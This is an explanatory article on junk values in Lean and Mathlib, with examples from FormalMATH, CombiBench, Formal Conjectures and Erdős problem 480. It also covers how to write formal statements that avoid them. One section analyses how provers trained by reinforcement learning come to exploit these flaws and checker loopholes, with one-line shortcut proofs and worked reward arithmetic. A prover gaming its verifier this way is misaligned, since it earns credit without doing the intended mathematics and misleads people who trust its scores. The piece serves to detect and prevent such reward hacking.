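- N as intended = {1, 2, 5, 10, 17, 26, …}
- N in Lean = {5, 10, 17, 26, …}

In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2. M still contains 2, so M is not a subset of N, and the formal statement is false. The reverse inclusion, which is false on paper, can be proved in Lean.

The statement includes the guard 0 < b, but this doesn't help because the subtraction gives the right value only when 4b ≤ b². The order of the terms also matters, even though a mathematician would treat the two expressions as the same. `b^2 + 5 - 4 * b` would have given the right values, because b² + 5 is always larger than 4b.

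No prover can prove a false statement, so an item like this one lowers the pass rate (the share of a prover's attempts that the kernel accepts) however good the prover is. A statement that has become too easy raises the pass rate. Ammanamanchi and colleagues observe that one benchmark can contain both kinds of statement and that their effects can partly cancel, which makes the overall score hard to interpret.

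### A different answer

Some formal statements remain sensible problems, but with another solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use the following three in the prompts of a model-based audit:

| Informal problem | Intended answer | Answer in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| the least integer n with 1/2 < n/9 | 5 | 9 |
| the day t, from 1 to 6, on which t² − 12t + 180 = 160 | 2 | none |
| the positive integers k and n for which 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n² | k = 2, n = 4 | none |

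The formal version of the problem about n/9 is `IsLeast {n | 1/2 < n/9} 5`. Its numerals default to natural numbers, so 1/2 is 0 and the condition becomes 0 < n/9. Since n/9 is 0 for every n up to 8 and 1 at n = 9, the least solution is 9, and the formal statement, which gives 5, is false. The error comes from rounding rather than a junk value, but the same kind of substitution exposes it.

The problem requires n to be a whole number and the division to be exact. Declaring n to be a real number would not fix the statement, because the solutions would then be all the reals above 4.5, which have no least element.

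In the problem about days, t² is smaller than 12t on all six days. The subtraction gives 0 each time, so the expression is 180 every day and never reaches 160.

The divisibility problem loses its only solution. With k = 2 and n = 4, the difference is 49 − 81 = −32, which divides 16 + 16 = 32. Lean computes the difference as 0, and 0 divides no number except 0. The formal statement is an "if and only if" with k = 2 and n = 4 on its right side, so at those values the right side is true but the left side is false.

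In all three formal statements, the author included the expected answer, so the change of meaning made them false. The outcome is worse if the prover has to supply the answer. It could then give 9 as the answer to the n/9 problem and prove the resulting statement, and the kernel would accept the proof as valid even though 9 is the wrong answer to the intended problem.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in Lean, discusses an even subtler case, in which the task is to complete `1 / 2 * 2 = ?`. Lean settles the type of an equation only after examining both sides, so the answer can determine the type. The natural number 0 is correct, because division of natural numbers rounds 1/2 down to 0, but the rational number 1 is also correct. The benchmark avoids this ambiguity by declaring the answer's type separately, before the solver fills in the answer.

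### What happens to a divergent series

Let S be the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, written with Mathlib's `∑'` over the reals. Its partial sums grow without limit, so Lean's value for S is 0. Any claim about S is then a claim about 0:

- S ≤ 1 is true in Lean, although the first two terms already add up to 1.5.
- S ≥ 1 is false, although every partial sum is at least 1.
- "S is irrational" is false, because 0 is rational.

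The automatic upper bound matters most when convergence is the hard part of a problem. On paper, proving that a series of nonnegative terms sums to at most 2 also proves that the series converges. In Lean, a divergent series also satisfies the bound, so a proof can handle the divergent case in one line and assume convergence in the other.

Lower bounds have the opposite problem, since a junk value can make a true statement false. By the comparison principle, if 0 ≤ aₙ ≤ bₙ for every n, then the sum of the aₙ is at most the sum of the bₙ. Let aₙ be 1/2ⁿ, starting from n = 0, and let every bₙ be 1. The sum of the aₙ is 2, but the sum of the bₙ diverges, so Lean gives it the value 0 and the conclusion becomes 2 ≤ 0. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, a report on ByteDance's prover, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) describe this pattern to a language model that checks proposed lemmas, and tell it to mark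 a lemma as incorrect if it puts a positive quantity below a divergent sum.

A claim of irrationality often comes with a "for all", as in "for every sequence of positive integers aₙ of a certain kind, the sum of the 1/aₙ is irrational". If the formal version of "a certain kind" admits even one sequence whose series diverges, the formal statement is false even if the intended theorem is true, because Mathlib gives a divergent series the sum 0, which is rational. The same sequence trivially answers the opposite question, whether some sequence of that kind has a rational sum.

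A hypothesis about the sum of a series can also hold for divergent series that the author never considered. In ordinary mathematics, if a series of nonnegative terms has sum 0, every term is 0. In Lean the series 1 + 1 + 1 + … also has sum 0, so the statement is false without a hypothesis that the series converges.

These errors can occur even when a series converges in the textbook sense. The default `∑'` gives 0 for the alternating series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − …, whose true sum is log 2, about 0.693. One can therefore prove in Lean that the sum is at most 1/2, and disprove the true claim that it is irrational.

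### When nothing changes

Many statements with unguarded operations still mean what their authors intended, some because their hypotheses rule out the junk value. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, instruct a language model to compare formal statements with their sources, and they include one such case so that the model will not reject it. The problem is to show that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n. The formal statement subtracts in ℕ, but an odd natural number is at least 1, so n² is also at least 1 and the subtraction gives the usual result.

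Other statements do cover inputs that produce junk values, but they are still true there. The prompt in *Seed-Prover 1.5* mistakenly gives "the derivative of log is 1/x" as an example of a fact that becomes unprovable if the formal statement lacks a precondition such as x ≠ 0. With Mathlib's `deriv`, the equation is true for every real x without the precondition. At x = 0 the logarithm has no derivative, so the left side is 0, and 1/0 on the right is also 0. For negative x, Mathlib's logarithm is log(−x), whose derivative is 1/x. A missing precondition is a reason to check a statement, but the statement may still be correct.

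Group theory has many harmless cases. `Nat.card` gives 0 for an infinite group, and Thomas Browning remarked in Srinivas's thread that most theorems about the sizes of groups involve only multiplication and divisibility, for which 0 is the perfect value. By Lagrange's theorem, for example, the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group. Every natural number divides 0, so the theorem also holds in Lean for infinite groups and doesn't need a finiteness hypothesis.

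Miller went further and argued that 0 is mathematically meaningful here. The integers n for which gⁿ is the identity are the multiples of some number m ≥ 0. If g has finite order, m is that order and the number of distinct powers of g. If g has infinite order, only the zeroth power is the identity, so m is 0, which is also the value `Nat.card` returns for the infinite set of powers.

The same 0 causes problems when a theorem compares sizes. Every group with at most five elements is commutative, but the formal statement is false if its hypothesis is `Nat.card G ≤ 5`. Every infinite group satisfies that hypothesis because its `Nat.card` is 0, and many infinite groups are not commutative.

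### Junk values inside definitions

A formal statement can depend on a junk value even when no division or subtraction appears in it, because the operation may be inside a definition. The theorem that Meiburg and colleagues formalized is an example. It concerns how reliably an experimenter can distinguish many copies of a quantum state ρ from a set of alternative states. It uses the relative entropy D(ρ‖σ), which measures how distinguishable ρ is from an alternative σ. The textbook definition gives a formula for some pairs of states and sets D to ∞ when σ lacks a component that ρ has.

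Meiburg and colleagues chose a number type that includes ∞. Under Mathlib's usual practice, they would have used 0 instead of ∞ and worked with ordinary real numbers. But D is also 0 when ρ and σ are identical, so the states furthest from ρ would have counted as the closest. The theorem takes the minimum of D over all the alternative states, so a single alternative that lacks a component of ρ would have reduced that minimum to 0. Including ∞ made their proofs longer, but it exposed a step in the published argument that subtracted one relative entropy from another without ruling out ∞ − ∞.

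Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected several definitions that covered too many inputs. One, meant to express that all the coefficients of a polynomial are odd, required `f.coeff i` to be odd for every natural number i. The coefficient is 0 for every i above the polynomial's degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial had the property. A statement that assumed the property would have been vacuously true, and a statement that such a polynomial exists would have been false.

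Another definition, of groups of polynomial growth, counted the elements that are products of at most n generators. It required this count to be at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d and every natural number n. At n = 0 the count is 1, for the identity element, but the bound is 0 unless d = 0, since 0⁰ = 1. So d had to be 0, the bound was constant, and only finite groups satisfied the definition. The integers failed it even though their count is only 2n + 1. Requiring n > 0 fixed the definition.

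The surrounding definitions can also cancel the effect of a subtraction. The appendix of Xu and colleagues formalizes the problem of showing that, for a prime p of the form 4t + 1, a is a primitive root modulo p exactly when −a is. The formal version takes a natural number a and writes −a as `p - a`. With p = 5 and a = 7, this difference is 0, which is not a primitive root modulo 5, although 7 is. This would make the statement false if Mathlib's `IsPrimitiveRoot a p` meant that a is a primitive root modulo p, but it means that a is a primitive p-th root of unity, that is, aᵖ = 1 and no smaller positive power of a equals 1. No natural number has this property when p is prime, so both sides of the equivalence are always false and the statement is trivially true.

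### How to read a formal statement

Xu and colleagues tell their model to examine each variable's type, find values that the problem was not meant to include, and substitute them. A human reader can do the same in four steps.

1. Find every total function in the statement. Besides the visible `-`, `/`, `√` and `∑'`, this means opening each definition that the statement uses and checking the type in which each operation takes place.

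2. Ask whether an input outside the natural domain is reachable. The type of a variable gives the possible inputs, and the hypotheses remove some of them. For natural numbers, 0 and 1 are the values to try first. For a difference, try making the second number larger than the first. For a series or an integral, look for a case that diverges. If the hypotheses exclude every such input, the operation is safe.

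3. Substitute the value that Lean actually returns, and take it from Mathlib's definition, not from memory or a summary. The list in *Seed-Prover 1.5* gives log x = 0 for every x ≤ 0, as does the appendix of Ammanamanchi and colleagues. With that value, "if log x = 1, then x = e" looks safe, since a negative x could not satisfy the hypothesis. Mathlib's actual value for log(−e) is 1, so x = −e is a counterexample.

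4. See which way the claim moves. If the substitution gives a false instance of a "for all" conclusion, the statement is false. If it gives a true instance of a "there exists" conclusion, the statement is trivial. If it makes a hypothesis impossible, the statement is vacuous, and if it makes a hypothesis true in unintended cases, the conclusion has to hold in those cases too. Where ordinary mathematics gives the expression a value in a larger number system, as with 2 − 3, work out the claim with that value as well and compare the two results.

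## How provers trained by reinforcement learning come to exploit junk values

A human reader finds a missing guard by substituting 0 and working out what Lean returns. A prover can arrive at the same substitution without looking for mistakes. If the proofs that the kernel accepts depend on a junk value, training makes the prover more likely to repeat the approach that produced them. "Exploit" here describes this outcome and doesn't imply that the prover recognises the flaw in the formal statement.

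### The reward

The prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* receives a reward of 1 when Lean verifies a complete proof and −1 otherwise. During an attempt, it may call tools up to 28 times to check a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib or run a Python program. The reward depends only on the final result, so an accepted proof that just substitutes x = 0 also receives 1.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, train a smaller prover on a similar signal, and their formula shows what the signal leaves out. The prover writes a group of proofs for one formal statement, and each proof gets a reward R. Training then uses the proof's advantage, which compares R with the rest of the group:

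advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the text of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If a share p of the group passes, every accepted proof has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and every rejected proof has −√(p/(1 − p)). These values are the same whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1 and −1, because the formula cancels any shift or change of scale. They depend only on p, so an accepted proof that uses a junk value gets the same advantage as one that doesn't.

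### Why the shortcut turns up

Training can only reinforce a proof that the prover has already produced. With junk values that is a low bar, because Lean's standard tools handle them routinely:

| Tactic or lemma | Effect outside the natural domain |
|---|---|
| `simp`, using `div_zero` | replaces a / 0 with 0 |
| `simp`, using `Nat.divisors_zero` | replaces the set of divisors of 0 with the empty set |
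| `omega` | splits a − b in ℕ into the ordinary case and the case where the result is 0 |
| `deriv_zero_of_not_differentiableAt` | gives the derivative 0 where none exists |
| `integral_undef` | gives the integral 0 if the function is not integrable |
| `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable` | gives the sum 0 if the series does not converge |

The `simp` tactic simplifies a goal using a large stock of known equations, and `omega` solves goals in linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Both are among the first tactics a Lean user tries. Many proofs in Mathlib begin by splitting on whether a denominator is 0 and close the zero case with `simp`. A model trained on Mathlib will therefore often try the zero case first, whether or not the statement is flawed.

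The resulting proofs can be very short. For "there exists a real x with 1/x = 0", the whole proof is `⟨0, by simp⟩`, which supplies x = 0 and uses `simp` for the arithmetic. In FormalMATH problem 48, the hypothesis h becomes 0 = 1 at n = 0, so the proof `absurd (h 0) (by simp)` applies h to 0 and uses `simp` to refute the result.

The junk values in the last three rows of the table are harder to exploit. To replace a series with 0, for example, the prover must first prove that the series diverges, which may be difficult. Shortcuts that use division and subtraction should therefore appear earlier and more often than those that use sums and integrals.

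### One training step, with invented numbers

Suppose a formal statement has a hard intended proof but can also be proved by setting n = 0 and using a junk value. In an example with invented numbers, a prover makes 100 attempts. It tries the intended argument in 80 of them and succeeds 8 times. In the other 20 it sets n = 0 and succeeds 18 times, failing twice because of mistakes in the Lean code.

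The pass rate is 26%. Each accepted proof has the advantage √(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.69, and each rejected proof has −√(0.26/0.74) ≈ −0.59. Averaged over each approach, this gives:

| Approach | Attempts | Accepted | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| intended argument | 80 | 8 | −0.36 |
| substitute 0 | 20 | 18 | +1.46 |

The shortcut accounts for a fifth of the attempts but more than two thirds of the accepted proofs. The intended argument gets a negative total because its 72 failures outweigh its eight successes, even though each success earns full credit. This step therefore trains the prover to substitute 0 and, on average, to move away from the mathematics the problem was meant to test.

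The effect weakens as more of the prover's proofs use the shortcut. At a pass rate of 90%, an accepted proof has an advantage of only 0.33. Ji and colleagues leave out any group in which every proof passes or every proof fails, because there are no differences in reward to compare. A statement therefore stops influencing training only after the prover has learned to find its shortcut every time.

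Training on faithful statements discourages substituting 0, because attempts that rely on it fail. The net effect depends on how many flawed statements the training set contains and on how well the prover can tell where the substitution works. But a prover with 28 tool calls can use one to try the zero case and go on to the intended argument if that fails, so the habit is only a small disadvantage on faithful statements.

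### Which flawed statements stay in the training set

Training on statements that are far too easy or far too hard wastes computation, so developers often measure pass rates first and discard statements with very high or very low rates. This filtering also affects flawed statements.

Ji and colleagues use an autoformalizer to translate informal problems from the NuminaMath collection into Lean. The prover attempts each formal statement eight times, and they keep the statements it proves in one to four of those attempts. This leaves about 3,800 statements for one of their two starting models and 1,700 for the other.

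*Seed-Prover 1.5* uses public datasets and textbooks that its developers formalized in-house. Before reinforcement learning, an earlier version of the prover attempts each statement in a setting the paper writes as 4 × 8. When a trajectory (one continuous attempt) fails, the model summarises what it tried and starts another from the summary. The developers drop any statement that the model proves more than three times, and any that it cannot prove under any of their prompts. They keep statements that it can prove only with a summary. If 4 × 8 means four runs of up to eight trajectories each, proving a statement more than three times means proving it in all four runs.

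This invented example starts with 100 statements of each kind. It assumes that attempts are independent, which is not quite true when one trajectory begins with a summary of the last. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. The first filter keeps a statement when one to four of eight attempts pass. For the second filter, a run succeeds with probability r = 1 − (1 − p)⁸, and the filter keeps the statement with probability 1 − r⁴ − (1 − r)⁴.

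| Invented kind of statement | p | Kept by the 1/8-to-1/2 filter | Kept if one to three of four runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| false because of a junk value | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| flawed, shortcut almost always found | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| flawed, shortcut sometimes found | 26% | 88 | 31 |
| flawed, shortcut rarely found | 2% | 15 | 48 |
| faithful, moderately hard | 26% | 88 | 31 |

Both filters remove statements with the most blatant shortcuts, as well as statements that a junk value has made false, since nobody can prove those. The flawed statements that remain are those whose shortcut the prover finds some of the time. The filters cannot distinguish these from faithful problems of moderate difficulty, as the third and fifth rows show. The prover also learns the most from these statements, because their groups contain both accepted and rejected proofs.

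The second filter keeps more statements with rare shortcuts because each run has several chances to find one. A developer who wants harder training problems and allows more search per statement will therefore keep statements with subtler flaws and discard more of those with obvious ones.

### When a disproof also counts

Some systems may answer a formal statement by proving its negation. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover trained by reinforcement learning, returns a proof, a disproof or a failure (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a model can score by proving either a conjecture or its negation.

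If training rewards both answers, statements that a junk value has made false are no longer useless to the prover. The negation of a "for all" statement is a "there exists" statement, and one bad input is enough to prove it. For example, the following term disproves "for all real x, 1/x ≠ 0":

`fun h => h 0 (by simp)`

It assumes the statement as h, applies it to 0, and uses `simp` to show that 1/0 is 0. The pass rate in the first row of the invented table would then rise above 0, and the filter might keep those statements too. The prover can then earn a reward from a missing guard whether the omission makes the statement true or false.

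Some false statements are hard to disprove. *Formal Conjectures* audited a fixed set of 100 problems and found four that were unprovable as stated. AlphaProof attempted every problem ten times at each of two search budgets and disproved none. The effect of rewarding disproofs therefore depends on whether the flaw lies at an input as obvious as 0.

Disproofs can also mislead a system that uses them to plan. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, a second model divides a theorem into lemmas, and the prover tries to prove or disprove each one. After a disproof, the second model revises the plan. If the lemma is correct in ordinary mathematics and fails in Lean only when a denominator is zero, the right revision is to add the hypothesis that the denominator is nonzero. The system may abandon a good idea instead.

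### Search without further training

A prover can also find a junk-value shortcut without reinforcement learning on similar statements, if it searches long enough and stops at the first accepted proof. The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, a system by Tsoukalas and colleagues, runs a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a loop with Lean's error messages. It solved all nine Erdős problems that the full system solved, although the harder ones cost more.

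The full system could run up to 3,000 episodes on a problem, where an episode is one extended exchange between the model and its tools. Suppose a formal statement has a shortcut that turns up in one episode in a thousand. If episodes were independent, the chance of finding it within 3,000 would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. For an open problem, the intended proof may be out of reach. An accepted proof is therefore more likely to rely on a flaw in the statement when the problem is harder.

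### Erdős problem 480

The best documented case involves Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. In *Formalization of Erdős problems*, Boris Alexeev describes running it on Erdős problems that the Formal Conjectures project had already stated in Lean. The formalization of problem 480 required m ≠ 0 where its author had meant n ≠ 0. Alexeev reports that Aristotle found a counterexample that used this slip, and that junk values were involved.

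The problem is about a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … of numbers between 0 and 1. *Problem #480* attributes the conjecture to Newman. Roughly, terms that are n places apart must come within about 1/(√5 · n) of each other again and again, for a suitable n. Chung and Graham proved this in 1984 and found the best possible constant, which is about 0.394 instead of 1/√5 ≈ 0.447. A simple way to write the conjecture is that infinitely many pairs (m, n) satisfy

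|x_{m+n} − x_m| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

Here n is the gap between the two terms, so it has to be positive. With the guard on m instead, Lean also allows n = 0:

1. The left side becomes |x_m − x_m|, which is 0.
2. The right side becomes 1/(√5 · 0), which is 1/0, and Lean evaluates it as 0.
3. The inequality is now 0 ≤ 0, which is true for every m.
4. The pairs (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and so on all qualify, and there are infinitely many of them.

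This proves the formal statement for every sequence, without using the fact that the terms lie between 0 and 1. The proof depends on both the misplaced guard and the junk value. On paper, the right side is undefined at n = 0, so these pairs would not count.

It is less certain that Aristotle used exactly this argument. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote that Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting a formalization error, whereas Alexeev calls the result a counterexample. Neither account includes the Lean statement that Aristotle received. The version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 480* also has a different left side, |x_{m+n} − x_n|. At n = 0, that version reduces to |x_m − x₀| ≤ 0, which holds only when x_m equals x₀, so the four steps above don't prove it.

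The change of index makes the problem easy for another reason. In this version m is the gap, so the guard m ≠ 0 is in the right place. If only finitely many pairs satisfied the inequality, then for every n past some index, all later terms would be more than 1/(√5 · n) away from x_n. Intervals of length 1/(√5 · n) centred on these x_n would therefore not overlap. Their lengths would add up to infinity, like the harmonic series, but they would all lie in a bounded stretch of the line, which is impossible. The proof takes a few lines and uses no junk value, but it doesn't establish Newman's conjecture either.

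The same page has a companion theorem that may explain the word "counterexample". It states that Chung and Graham's c ≈ 2.535 is the greatest number C such that, for every small ε > 0 and every sequence, some n satisfies |x_{n+m} − x_m| < 1/((C − ε) · n) for infinitely many m. As in Alexeev's description, the guard is on m, although n is the gap. With the strict sign `<`, n = 0 gives 0 < 0, which is false, so the missing guard on n does no harm. If an earlier version had `≤`, n = 0 would give 0 ≤ 0 whatever C was. Every positive C would then have the property, so there would be no greatest one, and a prover could refute the theorem. This reconstruction fits both accounts, but neither confirms it.

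### Similar cases without a junk value

An early formal statement in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, also mishandled 0. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the problem involved a sequence W whose smallest period was N. The formal hypothesis was that W did not have period N′ for any N′ < N. But every sequence has period 0, since shifting it by 0 places changes nothing. For positive N, the hypothesis therefore included the false claim that W does not have period 0.

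A prover could ignore the conclusion and derive a contradiction. The tactic `exfalso` replaces the goal with "false". Applying the hypothesis to N′ = 0 then shows that W lacks period 0, but `simp` proves that W has it. The proof has the same structure as the one for FormalMATH problem 48, but it does not use a junk value, because adding 0 to an index is a well-defined operation. N′ = 0 is a degenerate input, and requiring N′ > 0 would exclude it.

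Rounding can also lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A message in the Zulip Chat Archive describes a formalization project in which an inequality was meant to include n to the power 3/2. Lean divided 3 by 2 as natural numbers and rounded the result down to 1, so the term became n. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had translated the statement from LaTeX, and the translation looked right and passed Lean's type check. The project corrected the inequality, removed the existing proof and opened a new task for the intended result.

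Other well-known cases have different causes. Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 used the hypotheses from a later wording by Erdős, which made the problem easier. AlphaProof Nexus first solved problems 125 and 741(i) under a reading of "density" that the problems' curators later amended, and then solved the amended versions too.

Counts of corrected errors do not show how many involved junk values either. *Formal Conjectures* reports 291 fixed misformalizations and classes 103 of them as semantic, meaning that the author overlooked how Lean represents a type or an operation. This class includes errors from truncated subtraction, but also errors unrelated to junk values, such as forgetting that ℕ includes 0 or using the wrong notion of a partition of a group. The total also includes errors that human reviewers found. When the project's maintainers inspect the proofs and disproofs that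 provers produce, they mostly find misformalizations, but the published classification does not record which of these depended on a junk value.

Carefully selected problems seem to allow few easy shortcuts. In the same 100-problem audit that found four unprovable statements, the auditors judged ten others unfaithful. Seven of these were still at least as hard as intended, and three were weaker than intended. At most two could be solved by a trivial shortcut of any kind.

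The results of Adamczewski and Bloom support the same conclusion. They used 68 conjectures: 50 from Formal Conjectures and 18 that they formalized with an automated pipeline and Bloom then reviewed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved five of them. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the other 63, between two and five on each, and proved or disproved none. Since either answer would have counted, it would probably have found a one-line shortcut at 0 if there were one. This evidence is indirect, and it concerns statements chosen by an expert rather than the output of an autoformalizer that feeds a training set.

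### Valid proofs and checker faults

All the junk-value proofs above are valid proofs of their formal statements. But a prover can also earn a reward when a bug makes the software around the kernel report success for a proof the kernel never properly checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues document one such bug, since fixed, in the Lean tactic `apply?`. They conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Their evidence is at least three proofs by one prover, which shows that such exploitation happens but not that it is inevitable.

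The two problems have different remedies. Adamczewski and Bloom pass every submission through comparator, which checks proofs against a trusted copy of the statement. It also compiles each submission in isolation, replays the proof through the kernel, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rejects any change to a definition the statement depends on. A proof that uses 1/0 = 0 passes all these checks.

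A developer who sees a suspicious jump in reward needs to run two experiments to tell whether the prover is exploiting junk values or a fault in the proof checker. The first is to replay the proof in a stricter checker, which exposes a checker fault but still accepts a junk-value proof. The second is to add the missing guard to the formal statement, which usually breaks a junk-value proof but doesn't remove a checker fault.

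### What training curves show

The argument that training increases the use of junk values is sound, but it is based on the reward formula rather than an observed increase. Neither *Seed-Prover 1.5* nor Ji and colleagues measured what share of accepted proofs depend on a junk value, or how that share changes during training. The Erdős 480 case shows that a prover found such a proof, but not that earlier rewards for similar proofs made the discovery more likely.

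In the published training curves for *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the share of successful attempts rises from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls falls from about 15 to 10, and the average length of an attempt falls from about 28,000 tokens (word fragments) to 17,000. Curves like these would appear if the prover was learning shortcuts, but also if it was getting better at mathematics, and the developers report that in many of the shortened attempts the model found the key lemma sooner.

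The prover also improved on 200 Putnam competition problems that its developers used to compare stages of training. This is evidence that the gains did not come mainly from flaws in the training statements, unless the test problems had similar flaws. Training could still have had a smaller effect of this kind, making the prover more inclined to try the zero case as well as more skilled.

To test whether training teaches a prover to exploit junk values, developers could run successive versions of it on pairs of formal statements kept out of the training set, one with a missing guard and one with the guard restored. If success on the unguarded versions rose much faster than success on the guarded ones, and the accepted proofs failed once the guard was in place, training would be the likely cause. The developers would also need a comparison prover trained on repaired statements, since general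 skill at Lean could make the shortcuts easier to find even if training had never rewarded one. Counting the proofs that mention `div_zero` would not be enough, because legitimate proofs use it too, such as in the c = 0 case of (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c.

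## Writing a statement that does not depend on junk values

It is easiest to deal with a junk value while writing the formal statement, before the statement is used to train a prover or added to a benchmark. An author can choose a type in which the operation is exact, convert the inputs first, rearrange the formula, add a guard, or describe the result by a relation instead of computing it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit prompts include a problem that defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for a day t from 1 to 6 and asks for a proof that P = 160 exactly when t = 2. On paper, P is 169, 160, 153, 148, 145 and 144 on the six days. In ℕ, t² − 12t truncates to 0 on every day, so P is always 180 and the formal statement is false.

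Every version in the table also has the hypothesis `1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6`, and t is a natural number except in the second row.

| Choice | Formal statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | `t^2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2` | false |
| declare `t : ℤ` | `t^2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2` | true, as intended |
| convert t first | `(t : ℤ)^2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2` | true, as intended |
| add instead of subtracting | `t^2 + 180 = 160 + 12 * t ↔ t = 2` | true, as intended |
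| add a guard | `12 * t ≤ t^2 → (t^2 - 12 * t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2)` | vacuous |
| describe P by a relation | `P + 12 * t = t^2 + 180 → (P = 160 ↔ t = 2)` | true, as intended |

### Choosing a type in which the operation is exact

Declaring t as an integer repairs the statement without changing the formula, so a reader can still compare it with the source symbol by symbol. The same change repairs FormalMATH problem 5164, the one about the sets M and N, if the author replaces ℕ by ℤ throughout. That statement already requires a and b to be positive.

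The drawback of ℤ is that it contains numbers the problem may not be about. In the problem about days, `1 ≤ t` excludes them. But `n ≤ 2 * n` is true for every natural number and false for −1, so an author who moves it to ℤ has to add `0 ≤ n`. Moving to the reals adds still more numbers. The problem about days keeps the same answer over the reals, since t² − 12t + 20 = (t − 2)(t − 10) has only integer roots, but the problem of the least integer n with 1/2 < n/9 loses its answer, since there is no least real n that satisfies the inequality.

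For sizes, limits and sums of nonnegative terms, the exact type is often one that includes ∞. "The set has at most ten elements" is safe with `encard` but not with `ncard`, which gives every infinite set size 0. *Formal Conjectures* uses `1 < ENat.card G` in its version of Erdős problem 274, which asks about ways of dividing a group with more than one element into pieces of different sizes. With `Nat.card`, every infinite group would have size 0 and would be excluded.

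Its version of problem 1054 asks whether the limsup of f(n)/n is ∞ and takes the quotient in the extended reals. ℝ has no ∞ to compare with, and the limsup in ℝ of a sequence unbounded above is the junk value 0.

Sums of nonnegative terms work well in `ℝ≥0∞`, the nonnegative reals with ∞ added, because every such sum has a value there. The harmonic series sums to ∞, so the claim that its sum is at most 1 is false, as it should be. But these types have their own conventions, and Meiburg's examples of junk values in Voss's thread include subtraction on `ℝ≥0∞`, which truncates as it does on ℕ.

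### Converting before subtracting or dividing

Sometimes a variable has to remain a natural number because it is also an exponent, an index or a number of elements. In the problem about 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ, Lean would reject an integer k as the exponent of an integer, since 7⁻¹ is not an integer. The author can leave k and n in ℕ and convert the numbers that Lean subtracts:

`(7 : ℤ)^k - 3^n ∣ (k : ℤ)^4 + n^2`

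The formal statement then regains its solution, k = 2 and n = 4.

In the problem about days, one conversion is enough, because after `(t : ℤ)^2` Lean converts the other t and the numerals to match. However, the version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote begins with `let P := t^2 - 12 * t + 180`, which gives P the type ℕ. Writing `(P : ℤ) = 160` afterwards doesn't help because P is already 180. Declaring `let P : ℤ := t^2 - 12 * t + 180` works because Lean then converts t before subtracting.

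Division needs a type with fractions. Converting to ℤ is no use, because integer division also rounds. The n/9 problem becomes

`IsLeast {n : ℕ | (1/2 : ℚ) < n / 9} 5`

Here n is still a whole number, and the division is exact. A fractional exponent also needs its own type annotation, as in the bound `(N : ℝ) ^ (0.49 : ℝ)` from one of Ben Green's open problems in *Formal Conjectures*. Division by zero is still possible, so `(a : ℚ) / b` needs `b ≠ 0`.

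Conversions make proofs more laborious because they fill goals with arrows that tactics such as `norm_cast` have to move around. If another part of the theorem contains `↑(a - b)`, turning it into `↑a - ↑b` requires a proof of b ≤ a. This requirement is reasonable, since the two expressions can differ when b ≤ a is false.

### Turning a subtraction into an addition

An equation a − b = c between integers is equivalent to a = b + c, which needs no subtraction. The problem about days becomes t² + 180 = 160 + 12t. Both sides are 184 at t = 2, and they differ on the other five days. The statement of FormalMATH problem 5164 could keep ℕ and define N by `x + 4 * b = b^2 + 5`.

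A congruence can similarly replace divisibility of a difference. In ℕ, `5 ∣ 2 - 4` is true because `2 - 4` is 0, which 5 divides. The congruence `2 ≡ 4 [MOD 5]` compares remainders without subtracting, so it is correctly false.

Recurrences are a common place for hidden subtraction. Suppose an author describes the Fibonacci numbers by

`∀ n, a n = a (n - 1) + a (n - 2)`

At n = 0, both indices on the right are 0, so a₀ = a₀ + a₀ and a₀ must be 0. At n = 1, both indices are again 0, so a₁ = 0 too. If the statement also assumes a₁ = 1, its hypotheses contradict each other and it is vacuous. Shifting the index avoids the problem:

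`∀ n, a (n + 2) = a (n + 1) + a n`

A quotient can be rewritten as a product in the same way. The condition 1/2 < n/9 is equivalent to 9 < 2n, which is safe in ℕ. But replacing a/b = c with a = c · b still needs a guard, because if a and b are both 0, the product version holds for every c. With inequalities, the sign of b also matters.

Addition can't replace a difference that is an input to another operation, such as the divisor 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ. Rearranging also makes the formal statement look less like its source, so a reviewer has to redo the algebra to compare them.

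An author can also rearrange a statement too much. Writing the condition on t as (t − 2)(t − 10) = 0 would give away most of the solution. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticise a formal version of another problem for this reason. The problem defines a ∗ b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 ∗ 6 = 100, but the formal version is just `2 ^ 6 + 6 ^ 2 = 100`.

### Adding a guard

A guard restricts the inputs and leaves the formula unchanged. It is the natural choice when the source already has the restriction, explicitly or by convention. If a problem concerns positive integers, `0 < n` belongs in the formal statement whether or not a junk value is involved. When 1/x appears in a textbook, the restriction x ≠ 0 is implicit.

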